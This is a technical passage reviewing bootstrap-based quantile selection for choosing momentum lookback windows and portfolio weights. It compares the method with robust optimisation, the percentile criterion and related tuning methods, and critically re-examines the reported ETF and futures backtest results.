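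When two candidates are truly tied, one nearly always leads in the sample by luck, and the resamples centre on that lead as if it were real. For example, the best of ten worthless lookback windows with independent errors should have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.69 over five years. Resampling adds noise equal in variance to the original sample's, so the winner in each resample averages about $\sqrt2 \times 0.69 = 0.97$. Half of that comes from the original sample and half from the resampling. The optimism bootstrap subtracts the average gap between the winner's resampled and original scores, which captures only the resampling half, about 0.49. This leaves a Sharpe ratio of 0.20, when the true value is zero.

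A longer record shrinks all these figures, but the correction leaves about 29% of the overstatement in place at any length. Berman and colleagues also consider a version that compares each resample's winning score with the original winning score to estimate the value of the truly best candidate. In this example it subtracts only 0.97 − 0.69 = 0.28, or 41% of the overstatement.

One remedy is the *m-out-of-n bootstrap*, which draws only $m$ observations from a dataset of $n$. Smaller resamples are noisier, so a parameter that led by chance in the original sample has less of an advantage. In theory the method works if $m$ grows with $n$ while $m/n$ shrinks towards zero, but this does not determine the best $m$ for a particular dataset.

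Berman and colleagues simulated two-version experiments with 20 to 100 participants to compare these corrections with cross-fitting and with plain sample splitting, which does not swap the halves.

| Method | Bias when the versions are tied | Effect on the choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | Partly removed | None | Heavy computation for confidence intervals |
| m-out-of-n bootstrap | Depends on $m$; a small $m$ overcorrects | None | A choice of $m$, plus the same computation |
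| Sample splitting | Close to zero | More mistakes | Estimate uses half the data |
| Cross-fitting | Close to zero | More mistakes | Confidence intervals can be too narrow in small samples |

A small $m$ overcorrects because averages over fewer people are noisier, and Berman and colleagues' procedure does not scale the resulting correction back to the full sample size. With 100 participants, their smaller setting draws only seven, and an average over seven people is almost four times as noisy as an average over 100. Rescaling might have improved the method's results.

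Splitting the data, so that one half is used to choose a version and the other to estimate its effect, keeps bias low but leads to more wrong choices. Suppose there are 50 people per version and the true difference between the versions is half a standard deviation. Berman and colleagues' formula implies that an analyst would pick the worse version 0.6% of the time when choosing on all the data and 3.9% of the time when choosing on half. Bootstrap corrections don't affect regret, the expected loss from choosing the worse version, because the analyst still chooses on the full sample and only the estimate changes.

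The bootstrap can still be useful at a tie, even though it fails there. Cross-fitting's estimates were less biased but noisier. The paper concludes that bootstrap correction had the lowest mean squared error for ties and near-ties, though it recommends Bayesian shrinkage for exact ties in its summary table. In simulations based on real website experiments, shrinkage had the lowest error with few versions, but bootstrap corrections did better as the number grew towards ten. The bootstrap's main weakness is confidence intervals, which need a second bootstrap inside the first. With 200 resamples at each level, a single interval takes 40,000 recalculations.

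Modified bootstraps may do better. *The Winner's Curse in Data-Driven Decision-Making* proposes one for marketing decisions such as pricing and personalised targeting, and reports that it reduces the winner's curse in most settings studied.

### What the record lacks and what the blocks cut

A block bootstrap can only rearrange days that occurred. If the record runs from 2010 to 2019, no resample contains a day from the 2008 crisis or any day worse than the worst one in the record. Resamples do contain new sequences, and several bad blocks in a row may produce a deeper drawdown than the real one. Resampling residuals can also produce a daily loss larger than any observed, when a large residual lands in a spell of high simulated volatility. But both methods assume that the market will keep behaving as it did during the record. To study other conditions, a researcher needs data that contain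 them. For example, *Neural Network Approach to Portfolio Optimization with Leverage Constraints* studies portfolios under high inflation by joining two inflationary periods, 1940–51 and 1968–85, and resampling only those.

Resampling in blocks also breaks any dependence that lasts longer than a block, which matters for momentum rules with long lookback windows. Oliveira and colleagues resample the prices and recompute the signal on each artificial history. A twelve-month signal covers about 252 trading days, so with blocks averaging ten days it spans about 25 unrelated pieces of the record. The table shows the average share of the lookback window that comes from the same block as the day being traded.

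| Average block length | 1-month window | 3-month window | 12-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 38% | 14% | 4% |
| 60 days | 84% | 61% | 23% |
| 252 days | 96% | 88% | 63% |

When a series is resampled in ten-day blocks, almost everything the twelve-month signal measures is unrelated to the next day's return. If returns over the past year predict the next month, as Moskowitz and colleagues found, the resamples lose most of that effect. Shorter windows lose less, so the comparison favours them. The resamples keep the asset's average drift, so a long window can still look profitable if the price rose over the whole record. Year-long blocks would preserve more of the momentum, but ten years of prices contain only about ten of them. Oliveira and colleagues do not report their block length, so it is unclear how much twelve-month momentum their resamples retained.

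Recomputing the signal on resampled prices makes the scores less likely to centre on the in-sample score, because the short blocks break up both real and chance long-range patterns. A trader can instead compute the signal once on the real prices and resample the strategy's daily returns. These resamples keep the twelve-month signal's gains, including those due to luck.

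## Choosing by a quantile of resampled performance

Bootstrap quantile selection gives each candidate many scores, one for each resample, and ranks the candidates by a chosen quantile of those scores.

### The steps

In the version of Oliveira, Guzman and Firoozye, which works for any score, the analyst takes four steps:

1. Draw $B$ resamples of the data, in blocks if the data are a time series.
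2. Score every candidate on every resample.
3. Reduce each candidate's $B$ scores to one number, such as their 25% quantile.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest number.

With $\hat V^{*b}(\theta)$ for the score of candidate $\theta$ on resample $b$, and $Q_\alpha$ for the quantile at level $\alpha$, the choice is

$$\hat\theta_\alpha = \arg\max_\theta\; Q_\alpha\big\{\hat V^{*1}(\theta),\dots,\hat V^{*B}(\theta)\big\}.$$

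Oliveira and colleagues allow other summaries in the third step, such as the average. In another variant, the analyst picks the candidate with the highest average score among those whose quantile is above some minimum.

For a trading rule, the candidates form a short list, such as lookback windows of one to twelve months. On each artificial price history, the program recomputes the momentum signal for each window, turns it into a position, simulates the trades and records the Sharpe ratio or maximum drawdown. With 1,000 resamples, each window has 1,000 Sharpe ratios, and its 25% quantile is roughly the 250th lowest. The program then selects the window with the highest 25% quantile.

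For a portfolio, a candidate is a set of weights $w$, one per asset, and there are infinitely many. Each resample gives a vector of average returns $\mu^*_b$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma^*_b$, which describes how much the assets vary and move together. Both come from the same draw, so any link between errors in the averages and errors in the covariances survives. The score is the average return less a penalty for variance:

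$$\hat V^{*b}(w) = w^\top\mu^*_b - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,w^\top\Sigma^*_b\,w,$$

where $\lambda$ is the investor's aversion to risk. The program finds the weights by gradient ascent. It starts from some weights, calculates the $B$ scores and their quantile, works out which small change in the weights would raise the quantile fastest, makes that change, and repeats.

The quantile is essentially the score of the resample that currently ranks 250th out of 1,000. As the weights change, another resample takes that rank and the direction of ascent can jump. The score on any single resample has only one peak, but a quantile of many such scores can have several, so gradient ascent may stop at one that is not the highest. The published steps also do not keep the weights within limits, although one of the experiments rules out short positions.

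### Two rules in one paper

The paper's equations take a quantile of each candidate's scores across the resamples, then select the candidate with the highest quantile, as above. The portfolio algorithm does the same. But the general algorithm and the one for trading rules first average each candidate's scores over the resamples, then take the percentile of those averages.

After the averaging, each candidate has a single number. Oliveira and colleagues probably took the percentile across candidates, so that the program picks the candidate whose average is at, say, the 25th percentile of all the averages. They can't have taken the percentile of each candidate's number separately, because the program would then pick the highest average at every level, and their results differ between levels.

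Five invented candidates show the difference. The quantiles assume that each candidate's resampled Sharpe ratios follow a normal distribution centred on its in-sample ratio.

| Candidate | Average Sharpe ratio | Standard error | 25% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.07 |

Plain optimisation picks A, which has the highest ratio. The equations pick B, because 0.43 beats A's 0.33. The printed algorithm sorts the five averages, finds that their 25th percentile is 0.20, and picks D. The two rules disagree at other levels too:

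| Level | Equations | Printed algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | B | E |
| 25% | B | D |
| 50% | A | C |
| 75% | A | B |

Choosing B over A is defensible caution, since it gives up a little measured performance for a much more reliable measurement. It is hard to defend choosing D, which has a lower average than B or C and is no more certain. The printed algorithm's choice also depends on the other candidates in the list. If the trader adds three more worthless candidates with an average of zero, the 25th percentile of the averages falls from 0.20 to zero and the algorithm picks a worthless candidate, while the equations still pick B.

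Oliveira and colleagues describe the momentum experiment as optimising, for example, the 25th percentile of the Sharpe ratio "across bootstrap samples". This matches the equations but not the algorithm they print for the experiment, so it is unclear which rule produced the results.

### A lower confidence bound

The effect of the equations' rule follows from the formulas, without any experiment. The resampled scores of a fixed candidate centre on its in-sample score $\hat V(\theta)$, and their standard deviation is roughly its standard error $\text{se}(\theta)$. If they are also roughly normal, then

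$$Q_\alpha(\theta) \approx \hat V(\theta) - k_\alpha\,\text{se}(\theta),$$

where $k_\alpha$ is 0.67 at the 25% level, 1.28 at 10% and 1.64 at 5%. An estimate minus a multiple of its standard error is a *lower confidence bound*. At the 50% level $k_\alpha$ is zero and the rule reproduces plain optimisation. Above 50% it is negative, so the rule adds a bonus for noise and favours the least certain candidates.

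Candidate B overtakes candidate A when

$$\hat V(A) - \hat V(B) < k_\alpha\,\big[\text{se}(A) - \text{se}(B)\big].$$

In the example, this condition becomes $0.10 < 0.30\,k_\alpha$, which holds at any level below about 37%. If the two standard errors are equal, the right side is zero at every level, so the rule picks the same candidate as plain optimisation. The level then affects only the forecast, which is more modest at low levels.

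The rule can therefore help when candidates have records of very different lengths. The strategy with a measured Sharpe ratio of 0.55 over twenty years has a standard error of about 0.22, and the one with 0.95 over two years has a standard error of about 0.71. At the 25% level their bounds are 0.40 and 0.47, so the two-year record still ranks first. At the 10% level they are 0.26 and 0.04, so the twenty-year record ranks first. Bayesian shrinkage also ranked the longer record first, but there the prior determines the degree of caution, whereas here the analyst sets it by choosing a level.

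Oliveira and colleagues describe the 25th percentile as ensuring robust performance in 75% of the bootstrapped scenarios. That is true of the resamples, but it is a poor guide to new data after a search for the best candidate. For one candidate fixed in advance, the 25th percentile is above the true value about a quarter of the time. For the winner of ten equally good candidates with independent errors of the same size, it is above the true value whenever the largest error exceeds 0.67 standard errors. The probability of this is $1-0.75^{10}$, or 94%.

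### Why the Sharpe ratio gives the rule little to work with

All the momentum rules for one asset have the same length of record, and for a Sharpe ratio that almost fixes the standard error. By Lo's formula for independent, normally distributed daily returns, an annual ratio $S$ measured over $T$ years has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+S^2/504}{T}}.$$

Over ten years, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is 0.3162 for a ratio of zero and 0.3165 for a ratio of one. It does not depend on the strategy's volatility. Every lookback window therefore gets almost the same deduction at a given quantile level, so the window with the highest in-sample ratio also has the highest quantile at every level.

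Real returns depart only slightly from the formula. If one window's returns had a day-to-day correlation of 0.1 and another's had none, the first window's standard error would be about 11% larger and its 25% quantile would be 0.02 lower. Strong negative skewness, meaning occasional large losses, would lower the quantile by less than 0.01. Effects this small can change which window is chosen only when the windows are nearly tied.

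If quantile selection picks a very different window from plain optimisation on the Sharpe ratio, caution about noise is therefore probably not the cause. The block bootstrap may be responsible, because short blocks break up long-range momentum. A long window's average resampled ratio may then fall well below a shorter window's, which would change the choice at every quantile level, including the median. Alternatively, the program may follow the printed algorithm, which is designed to reject the best candidate at all but the highest levels.

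Resampling gives the rule more information when the score is maximum drawdown. A window may have a small observed drawdown only because gains happened to separate its worst losses, and resampling can bring those losses together by reordering the blocks. Drawdowns also vary more for some windows than for others, since a strategy with a lower average return recovers more slowly and tends to have deeper and less predictable falls. Ranking by the median resampled drawdown can therefore differ from ranking by the observed drawdown.

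### Portfolios and uncertainty sets

Portfolios do differ in how uncertain their scores are, because a volatile portfolio's average return is harder to estimate than a calm one's. If errors in the covariance matrix are small enough to ignore, the lower bound for weights $w$ with $T$ years of data is

$$w^\top\hat\mu - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,w^\top\hat\Sigma\,w - k_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{w^\top\hat\Sigma\,w}{T}}.$$

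Operations researchers had already derived this formula in a different way. Palomar (2025), in *Robust Portfolios*, notes that ordinary mean-variance portfolios have been called "estimation-error maximizers" because the optimiser treats the estimated returns as exact. Robust optimisation replaces each estimate with an *uncertainty set*, a region that should contain the true value, and chooses the portfolio with the best worst-case performance over these sets.

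The set used in *Addressing Estimation Errors through Robust Portfolio Optimization* (Cornuéjols et al., 2024) is an ellipsoid around the estimated average returns:

$$\mathcal U = \big\{\mu : (\mu-\hat\mu)^\top\,\Xi^{-1}(\mu-\hat\mu)\le\kappa^2\big\},$$

where $\Xi$ describes the estimation errors and $\kappa$ sets the size. The worst average return for a portfolio within this set is $w^\top\hat\mu - \kappa\sqrt{w^\top\Xi\,w}$. With independent returns, $\Xi$ is $\hat\Sigma/T$, and the worst case is exactly $\kappa$ standard errors below the estimate. Bootstrap quantile selection at the 25% level is therefore close to worst-case optimisation with $\kappa = 0.67$. The bootstrap gets there without a formula for the errors, and it also picks up skewness and errors in the covariances.

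*Robust Portfolio Optimization*, a part of Palomar's chapter, describes a simpler set, a box that lets each parameter lie anywhere within a distance $\epsilon$ of its estimate. If the weights are all positive and add up to one, a box around the average returns lowers every portfolio's worst case by the same $\epsilon$, so the choice of portfolio doesn't change, just as equal standard errors leave the choice of window unchanged.

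For ellipsoids and bootstrap quantiles, the extra term depends only on the portfolio's variance. At the chosen weights, it has the same effect as raising the risk aversion $\lambda$ by $k_\alpha/(\sigma_w\sqrt T)$, where $\sigma_w$ is the portfolio's volatility. With ten years of data and 10% volatility, the 25% level adds about 2.1 to $\lambda$ and the 5% level about 5.2. In this approximation, optimising a low quantile gives the same portfolio as plain optimisation with a higher $\lambda$. A level above 50% lowers $\lambda$ and gives a riskier portfolio.

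If nothing restricts the weights, greater risk aversion shrinks all positions in proportion, so the Sharpe ratio is unchanged. If the weights must add up to one, greater risk aversion moves them towards the minimum-variance portfolio. This may well improve results on new data, but an investor could get the same effect by choosing a larger $\lambda$. A fair test of the bootstrap would therefore compare it with plain optimisation at several levels of risk aversion.

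An uncertainty set that contains the true values with a stated probability has to be much larger than the quantile rule's. For the average returns of 20 assets, an ellipsoid that does so with 75% probability needs a $\kappa$ of about 4.9, compared with 0.67 for the quantile rule. The larger set gives a guarantee for every portfolio at once, including the one the optimiser picks. The quantile rule's bound is valid only for a portfolio fixed in advance, which is why it failed so often for the best of ten windows.

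### The percentile criterion

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy for making a series of decisions, have studied almost the same rule. They often model the problem as a Markov decision process, in which the program's current state and action determine the probabilities of its next state. If the program has only a fixed set of past data, it has to estimate those probabilities.

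In 2010 Delage and Mannor proposed the *percentile criterion*, which picks the policy $\pi$ and the highest value $y$ such that

$$\Pr\big[\rho(\pi,\tilde P)\ge y\big]\ge 1-\epsilon.$$

Here $\rho(\pi,\tilde P)$ is the policy's expected total reward under transition probabilities $\tilde P$, which are random because the data leave the true probabilities uncertain. With $\epsilon$ at 25%, this maximises the 25% quantile of the expected reward. The bootstrap version uses resamples instead of Delage and Mannor's Bayesian posterior, which combines a prior with the data. A posterior from a good prior pulls lucky scores back towards the typical value, but the bootstrap does not.

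The optimisation is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that solves every case. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes an approximation by Delage and Mannor whose error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\epsilon N^*}$, where $N^*$ is the number of observations of the least-observed combination of state and action. A trader choosing among twelve lookback windows avoids the difficulty because a program can score all twelve. A trader searching over portfolio weights still faces it, and gradient ascent may miss the best answer.

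Most researchers replace the criterion with the worst case over an uncertainty set, also called an ambiguity set. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show how cautious this can be. In their example, an action has three possible outcomes, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The outcome probabilities are uncertain, but average 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. At 80% confidence, the worst-case reward over a standard ambiguity set is 0.025. The 20% quantile is far higher. Lobo and colleagues give it as 0.17, though an exact calculation from their distribution gives about 0.15.

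The set is too cautious because it allows for errors in every direction, including errors that hardly affect the reward. For instance, the split of probability between the two outcomes with a reward of 0.25 does not matter. This excess caution grows with the number of states. Lobo and colleagues instead take a quantile of the value of each action at each step, which needs no explicit set and gives a tighter lower bound on the criterion.

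Uncertainty about the model differs from randomness in the outcomes, which would remain even if the model were known exactly. The spread of resampled Sharpe ratios mostly reflects uncertainty about the model, so it shrinks as the record grows, and the quantile rule approaches plain optimisation. Much of the spread of resampled drawdowns comes from randomness in the order of returns, which more data do not remove. Choosing by a low quantile of drawdown therefore reflects aversion to risk as well as doubt about the estimate.

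### Choosing by an average loss across resamples

Statisticians used resamples to choose tuning parameters long before this. Léger and Romano (1990), in *Bootstrap Choice of Tuning Parameters*, consider a family of estimators for an unknown quantity, such as trimmed means, which discard a chosen share of the highest and lowest observations before averaging. The analyst applies each version to many resamples and measures how far its estimates fall from the value in the original dataset, which is treated as the true value. The analyst then chooses the version with the smallest average loss.

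This is an average, whereas Oliveira and colleagues' score is a quantile. More importantly, Léger and Romano judge each candidate by its error around a target that is known within the resampled world. That error depends mostly on the spread of the resampled estimates, whereas a trader who ranks windows by resampled Sharpe ratios also relies on the centre of those ratios, which reflects the luck in the original record.

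The simplest example is the choice between the mean and the median for estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution. For normal data the mean is better. In 10,000 simulated samples of ten observations each, the median's mean squared error was 38% higher than the mean's, while that of the estimator chosen by bootstrap was only 5% higher. In another set of simulations, where the median was better, the errors were 1.47 for the median, 1.75 for the bootstrap choice and 2.01 for the mean. With a large normal sample and squared error, cross-validation picks the median, the worse estimator, about half the time.

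Léger and Romano prove that the chosen parameter approaches the best one as the sample grows, if the best one is unique and the estimators behave regularly across the family. If the family is too large to search, the analyst can compare values from a finite grid or a random selection.

### Ng's percentile of validation scores

The method most similar to the printed algorithm is one that Ng proposed in 1997. In *Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation data*, Ng argues that when many models are compared on noisy validation data, a model with a higher validation error can be a better choice than the one with the lowest.

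Mislabelled data can cause this. Suppose 10 of 100 validation reviews have the wrong label. A perfect classifier disagrees with those ten labels and scores 90%. A classifier that scores 92% must agree with at least two of the wrong labels, so it misclassifies those reviews. With a long enough list of classifiers, some will probably score above 90% in this way, and plain optimisation picks one of them. The argument depends on shared errors like these, because if the errors were independent and equally large, and the models came from a common prior, the top scorer would still have the highest expected performance.

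Ng's algorithm, LOOCVCV, estimates how many models one can compare before further comparisons start to make the winner worse. If the best of 20 random models tends to do better on new data than the best of 1,000, the algorithm picks a model roughly 5% of the way down the ranked list of 1,000. LOOCVCV estimates this percentile from the data, whereas the analyst fixes it in the printed algorithm of Oliveira and colleagues. Ng's percentile can therefore stay near the top of the list when the validation data are clean.

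Ng reports that the method consistently beat picking the candidate with the lowest validation error in one set of experiments. As Schneider and colleagues point out, those experiments used noisy synthetic data, and with less noise the method can be too cautious and do worse than simpler rules. The method also needs a score that is an average over separate observations, which the Sharpe ratio and maximum drawdown are not. Candidates must also be drawn independently at random, which rules out a grid of lookback windows.

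Schneider and colleagues review other cautious ways to pick a final setting, which have had mixed results. In 2018, Lévesque tuned support vector machines, a type of classifier, on 118 datasets. Choosing the final setting on a separate selection set worsened results on new data because it left less data for tuning. Choosing by a smoothed estimate of each setting's performance, which borrows information from similar settings, tended to help. A rule from 1984 picks the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. In a 2024 study of models that predict patients' outcomes, that rule could produce badly calibrated probabilities when the sample was small.

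### Level, resamples, blocks and cost

The quantile level sets how much measured performance the analyst will give up for a smaller standard error. Oliveira and colleagues test levels from 10% to 90% for the momentum rules and 25%, 75% and 95% for portfolios, but they do not derive a best level and call for more work on the choice. An analyst who compares nine levels on the test data and reports the best is using that data to tune another hyperparameter.

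Using more resamples reduces the random error that the simulation adds. With ten years of data, the 25% quantile of a Sharpe ratio has a random error of about 0.043 with 100 resamples and 0.014 with 1,000. The error for the 5% quantile is about 0.021 with 1,000 resamples. Since similar windows have nearly equal quantiles, this error can affect which one is selected. Oliveira and colleagues limit it by using the same resamples for every candidate, so that an unusual resample tends to affect similar candidates alike.

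If the resampled scores are roughly normal and centre on the in-sample score, the analyst can estimate their 25th percentile with fewer resamples. The analyst uses the resamples only to estimate the standard error, then subtracts 0.67 times that figure from the in-sample score. With 200 resamples, this estimate has a random error of about 0.011, which is smaller than the error from taking the percentile directly from 1,000 resamples. This method does not suit maximum drawdown, because its resampled values are skewed and need not centre on the observed value.

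For momentum rules, block length may matter more than the quantile level. As the blocks get longer, the resamples resemble the real history more closely and the ranking moves back towards the in-sample one. Changing the block length alone could therefore change the selected window, so the selection is worth repeating at several lengths.

The computation grows with the number of candidates times the number of resamples. Testing twelve windows on 1,000 resamples for each of 21 assets takes 252,000 backtests instead of 252, which is manageable because each backtest is simple. The portfolio version needs only one set of averages and covariances per resample, but Oliveira and colleagues rebalance daily, so the whole optimisation runs about 250 times for each year of testing. Refitting machine learning models can take too much computation. Tuning 50 settings with 1,000 resamples would take 50,000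 fits, against 1,250 for nested cross-validation. An analyst can avoid this by fitting each setting once and resampling its errors on the individual validation observations. This adds almost no computation, but it measures only the luck in the validation data, not in the training data.

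## What the portfolio and momentum-trading experiments found

Oliveira and colleagues tested bootstrap quantile selection for choosing portfolio weights and lookback windows for momentum trading, and concluded that it beats plain optimisation at both. The portfolio results tend to favour it, but most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In the momentum test, the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample scores was smaller largely because the in-sample scores were lower.

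Nobody else appears to have repeated the experiments. In April 2026 the index EconPapers listed only the October 2025 version of the paper by Oliveira and colleagues, with no journal publication and no citations.

### Portfolios of exchange-traded funds

The portfolio test used 21 exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like a company's. Their holdings include American industries, small companies, emerging markets, bonds, gold, oil and the dollar. The daily prices start on 10 April 2006, but the paper gives no end date. Each day, the program estimated average returns and covariances from all the data so far, chose new weights, and recorded what they earned next, so the weights never depended on the returns used to evaluate them.

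The test compared the bootstrap rule, at the 95%, 75% and 25% levels, with three other methods: holding all funds in equal weight; classical mean-variance optimisation, which maximises average return less a penalty for variance; and robust optimisation with an ellipsoid around the estimated average returns. Each method ran once with positive weights only (long-only) and once with short positions allowed (long-short). Drawdowns are in percent.

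| Method | Long-only: Sharpe | Average drawdown | Maximum drawdown | Long-short: Sharpe | Average drawdown | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.21 | 21.2 | 54.4 | 0.21 | 21.2 | 54.4 |
| Classical mean-variance | 0.58 | 17.6 | 44.3 | 0.29 | 24.1 | 60.8 |
| Ellipsoidal robust | 0.32 | 17.9 | 47.4 | 0.47 | 14.0 | 41.5 |
| Bootstrap, 95% level | 0.78 | 12.4 | 40.2 | 0.38 | 12.4 | 38.5 |
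| Bootstrap, 75% level | 0.60 | 17.2 | 47.1 | 0.58 | 13.7 | 42.3 |
| Bootstrap, 25% level | 0.64 | 17.6 | 50.2 | 0.32 | 21.6 | 40.5 |

Oliveira and colleagues write that the bootstrap method "systematically outperforms" the classical and ellipsoidal methods on return, Sharpe ratio and drawdown. Across the twelve comparisons (three levels, two rival methods and two settings), the bootstrap had the higher Sharpe ratio in ten and the shallower maximum drawdown in eight.

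Both exceptions on the Sharpe ratio are in the long-short test, where the ellipsoidal method's ratio of 0.47 was higher than those of the 95% and 25% bootstrap levels. According to a chart caption in the paper, however, every bootstrap version beat the ellipsoidal method. In the long-only test, the 75% and 25% levels had deeper maximum drawdowns than classical optimisation. Oliveira and colleagues write that the ellipsoidal method gave slightly better downside protection than classical optimisation in that test, but its average and maximum drawdowns were both deeper.

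Still, all six bootstrap Sharpe ratios are higher than the classical method's in the same setting. This is what we would expect if treating estimates as exact makes the classical method perform worse, and the result does not depend on any in-sample figure.

### The best result came from the least cautious level

Bootstrap quantile selection is meant to guard against uncertain estimates, but a quantile level above 50% favours parameters whose estimates are more uncertain. Yet the best long-only result, 0.78, came from the 95% level. Taken at face value, this is evidence for choosing a high level.

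The "95" label might instead be a confidence level, which would make it the most cautious setting and its shallow drawdowns easier to explain. Oliveira and colleagues use numbers such as 75% and 90% this way when describing an older bootstrap method, where a larger confidence region means more caution. But the chart captions explicitly describe lower percentiles as more conservative, and the published formula is consistent with that.

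Lowering the level has no consistent effect on the Sharpe ratio. The long-only ratio falls from 0.78 to 0.60 and then rises to 0.64, while the long-short ratio is highest at the middle level. Someone who picked the 95% level for its long-only result and used it long-short would have got a Sharpe ratio of 0.38, less than the ellipsoidal method's. The average over the three levels is a fairer guide for someone with no basis for picking one. It is 0.67 long-only and 0.43 long-short, about 0.1 higher than classical optimisation's 0.58 and 0.29.

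### How much of the difference could be chance

The paper appeared in October 2025, so the record covers at most about 19.5 years. By Lo's formula, the standard error of each Sharpe ratio is therefore at least 0.23. Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, uses a more conservative version, which would give 0.26 for a ratio of 0.78. Lo's formula was meant for assets in general, but *Optimal Dynamic Strategies on Gaussian Returns* (2019) derived a standard error for strategies that trade on a signal and found that the usual formulas come very close to it when the signal is weak.

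Two portfolios of the same funds share much of their luck, so the difference between their Sharpe ratios is less noisy than two separate records would suggest. If their returns have a correlation of $\rho$ and the ratios are modest, the standard error of the difference over $T$ years is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{T}}.$$

The paper does not give the correlations. If they are 0.8, the standard error is about 0.14, and if they are 0.5, it is about 0.23, so the 95% level's long-only lead of 0.20 over classical optimisation is between 0.9 and 1.4 standard errors. Picking the best of three reported levels also inflates the lead. If all three levels and the classical method were equally good, with correlations of 0.8, the best of the three would still lead by about 0.09 on average.

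The bootstrap's long-only lead over the ellipsoidal method is more convincing, at 0.46, or two to three standard errors. But the ellipsoidal method's result depends heavily on the size of its ellipsoid, which Oliveira and colleagues do not report. A low quantile is nearly equivalent to a small ellipsoid, so a large difference between the two methods may only reflect different amounts of caution. The ellipsoidal method also does better than the bootstrap at two of the three levels in the long-short test.

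*Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026) measured the uncertainty in comparing a mean-variance portfolio with a simpler version of it by rerunning both on 100 resampled histories. The difference in Sharpe ratio was +0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to +0.26. With an interval that wide, a lead of 0.20 would be near the edge of what chance could produce.

*Dynamic Scenario-Based Portfolio Optimization for Multi-Asset ETFs* is a close match in design, with 30 funds, daily decisions and both long-only and limited long-short portfolios. It compares optimising on observed past returns with optimising on returns simulated from a fitted model. Over 946 trading days, the observed returns gave the higher Sharpe ratio in all twelve matched pairs, but the largest difference was only about 0.05 a year, and none of the 48 differences across four performance measures remained significant after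 correction for multiple testing. The twelve pairs held similar funds through the same market, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of a systematic advantage than twelve independent results would be. The six bootstrap portfolios are also far from independent, for the same reason.

### What the portfolio data leave out

Oliveira and colleagues omit details that could affect the results more than the choice of method does. They do not give the investor's risk aversion, although a quantile level above or below 50% acts much like a change in it. They also give no trading costs, although they rebalance the portfolio daily. In *Dynamic Scenario-Based Portfolio Optimization*, a strict cap held changes in the target weights to about 3% of the portfolio a year, but restoring those targets after price movements still took trades worth more than 40%. Without such a cap, mean-variance weights usually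 change much more.

Another problem is that the paper describes its prices as closing prices without saying whether they include dividends. Most of a bond fund's return comes from its payouts, so leaving them out would make bonds seem nearly worthless in every optimisation. It would also help explain the equal-weight portfolio's low return of 4.75% a year.

One of the 21 tickers, VIX, normally refers to an index of expected share-price volatility that nobody can buy directly, but the paper describes it as a fund. If the data contain the index, every portfolio's backtested returns include profits that no investor could have earned. The index moves by about 7% on a typical day, and a series that volatile has an average daily return of roughly 0.25% even if it ends where it began. Daily rebalancing turns that average into apparent profit, which could most inflate the results for high quantile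 levels, because they favour volatile holdings.

The volatilities in the tables are all between 20% and 22%, even for equal weights. This suggests that Oliveira and colleagues scaled the returns to a common 20% target, as they did for their charts. The scaling makes the drawdowns comparable across methods, but they differ from those of the original portfolios.

### One window for each asset

Oliveira and colleagues tested momentum trading on the same 21 funds and, separately, on 50 futures contracts on commodities, bonds, currencies and share indices. They used the first 80% of each asset's history to choose a lookback window, once by plain optimisation and once by the bootstrap rule at each of nine levels from 10% to 90%, then tested each choice on the last 20%. They averaged the results over assets and reported them in charts, with approximate figures in the text.

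| | Funds, plain optimisation | Funds, bootstrap levels | Futures, plain optimisation | Futures, bootstrap levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample Sharpe ratio | 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Shortfall on test data | nearly 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.6 | nearly 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Implied test Sharpe ratio | about −0.4 | −0.5 to 0.1 | about 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.2 |

The last row is the first minus the second, and its ranges cover every combination consistent with the text. On the funds, nearly every method had a negative Sharpe ratio in the test period. The decline was milder on futures, where many ratios stayed positive. The middle levels had the smallest shortfalls for both, and Oliveira and colleagues recommend levels of about 40% to 70%.

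### Where the smaller gap comes from

The reduction in the gap relative to plain optimisation has two parts:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{plain}} - \text{gap}_{\text{quantile}} = \underbrace{\big(\text{in-sample}_{\text{plain}} - \text{in-sample}_{\text{quantile}}\big)}_{\text{more modest record}} + \underbrace{\big(\text{test}_{\text{quantile}} - \text{test}_{\text{plain}}\big)}_{\text{better result}}.$$

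On futures, the gap between the in-sample and test ratios shrank by at most about 0.4, while the in-sample ratio fell by at least 0.3. At least three quarters of the reduction therefore came from the lower in-sample ratio. At a typical quantile level, an in-sample ratio of 0.2 and a gap of 0.1 would give a test ratio of 0.1, the same as plain optimisation. The trader would have earned the same return per unit of risk, but it would have been closer to the in-sample result.

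The strongest evidence for the method comes from the funds. The in-sample score fell by 0.4 to 0.5, and the gap between it and the test score shrank by 0.4 to 0.9. At the levels with the smallest gaps, only about half of the reduction came from the lower in-sample score. The rest came from a test score that was higher by as much as 0.4 or 0.5. Oliveira and colleagues report that plain optimisation was among the worst performers in the test period, so the improvement is real. But it only took the strategy from clearly losing money to roughly breaking even, which is about what a trader would have achieved by not trading.

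Selection luck cannot explain all of plain optimisation's decline on the funds. The training period was at most about 15.6 years, which gives each ratio a standard error of 0.25. Even with a dozen equally good windows whose errors had a correlation of 0.5, picking the best one would overstate its ratio by only about 0.3. The decline was nearly 1.0, and methods that avoided the top-scoring window also declined. Momentum trading on these funds probably had a bad few years, or the test period was unlucky.

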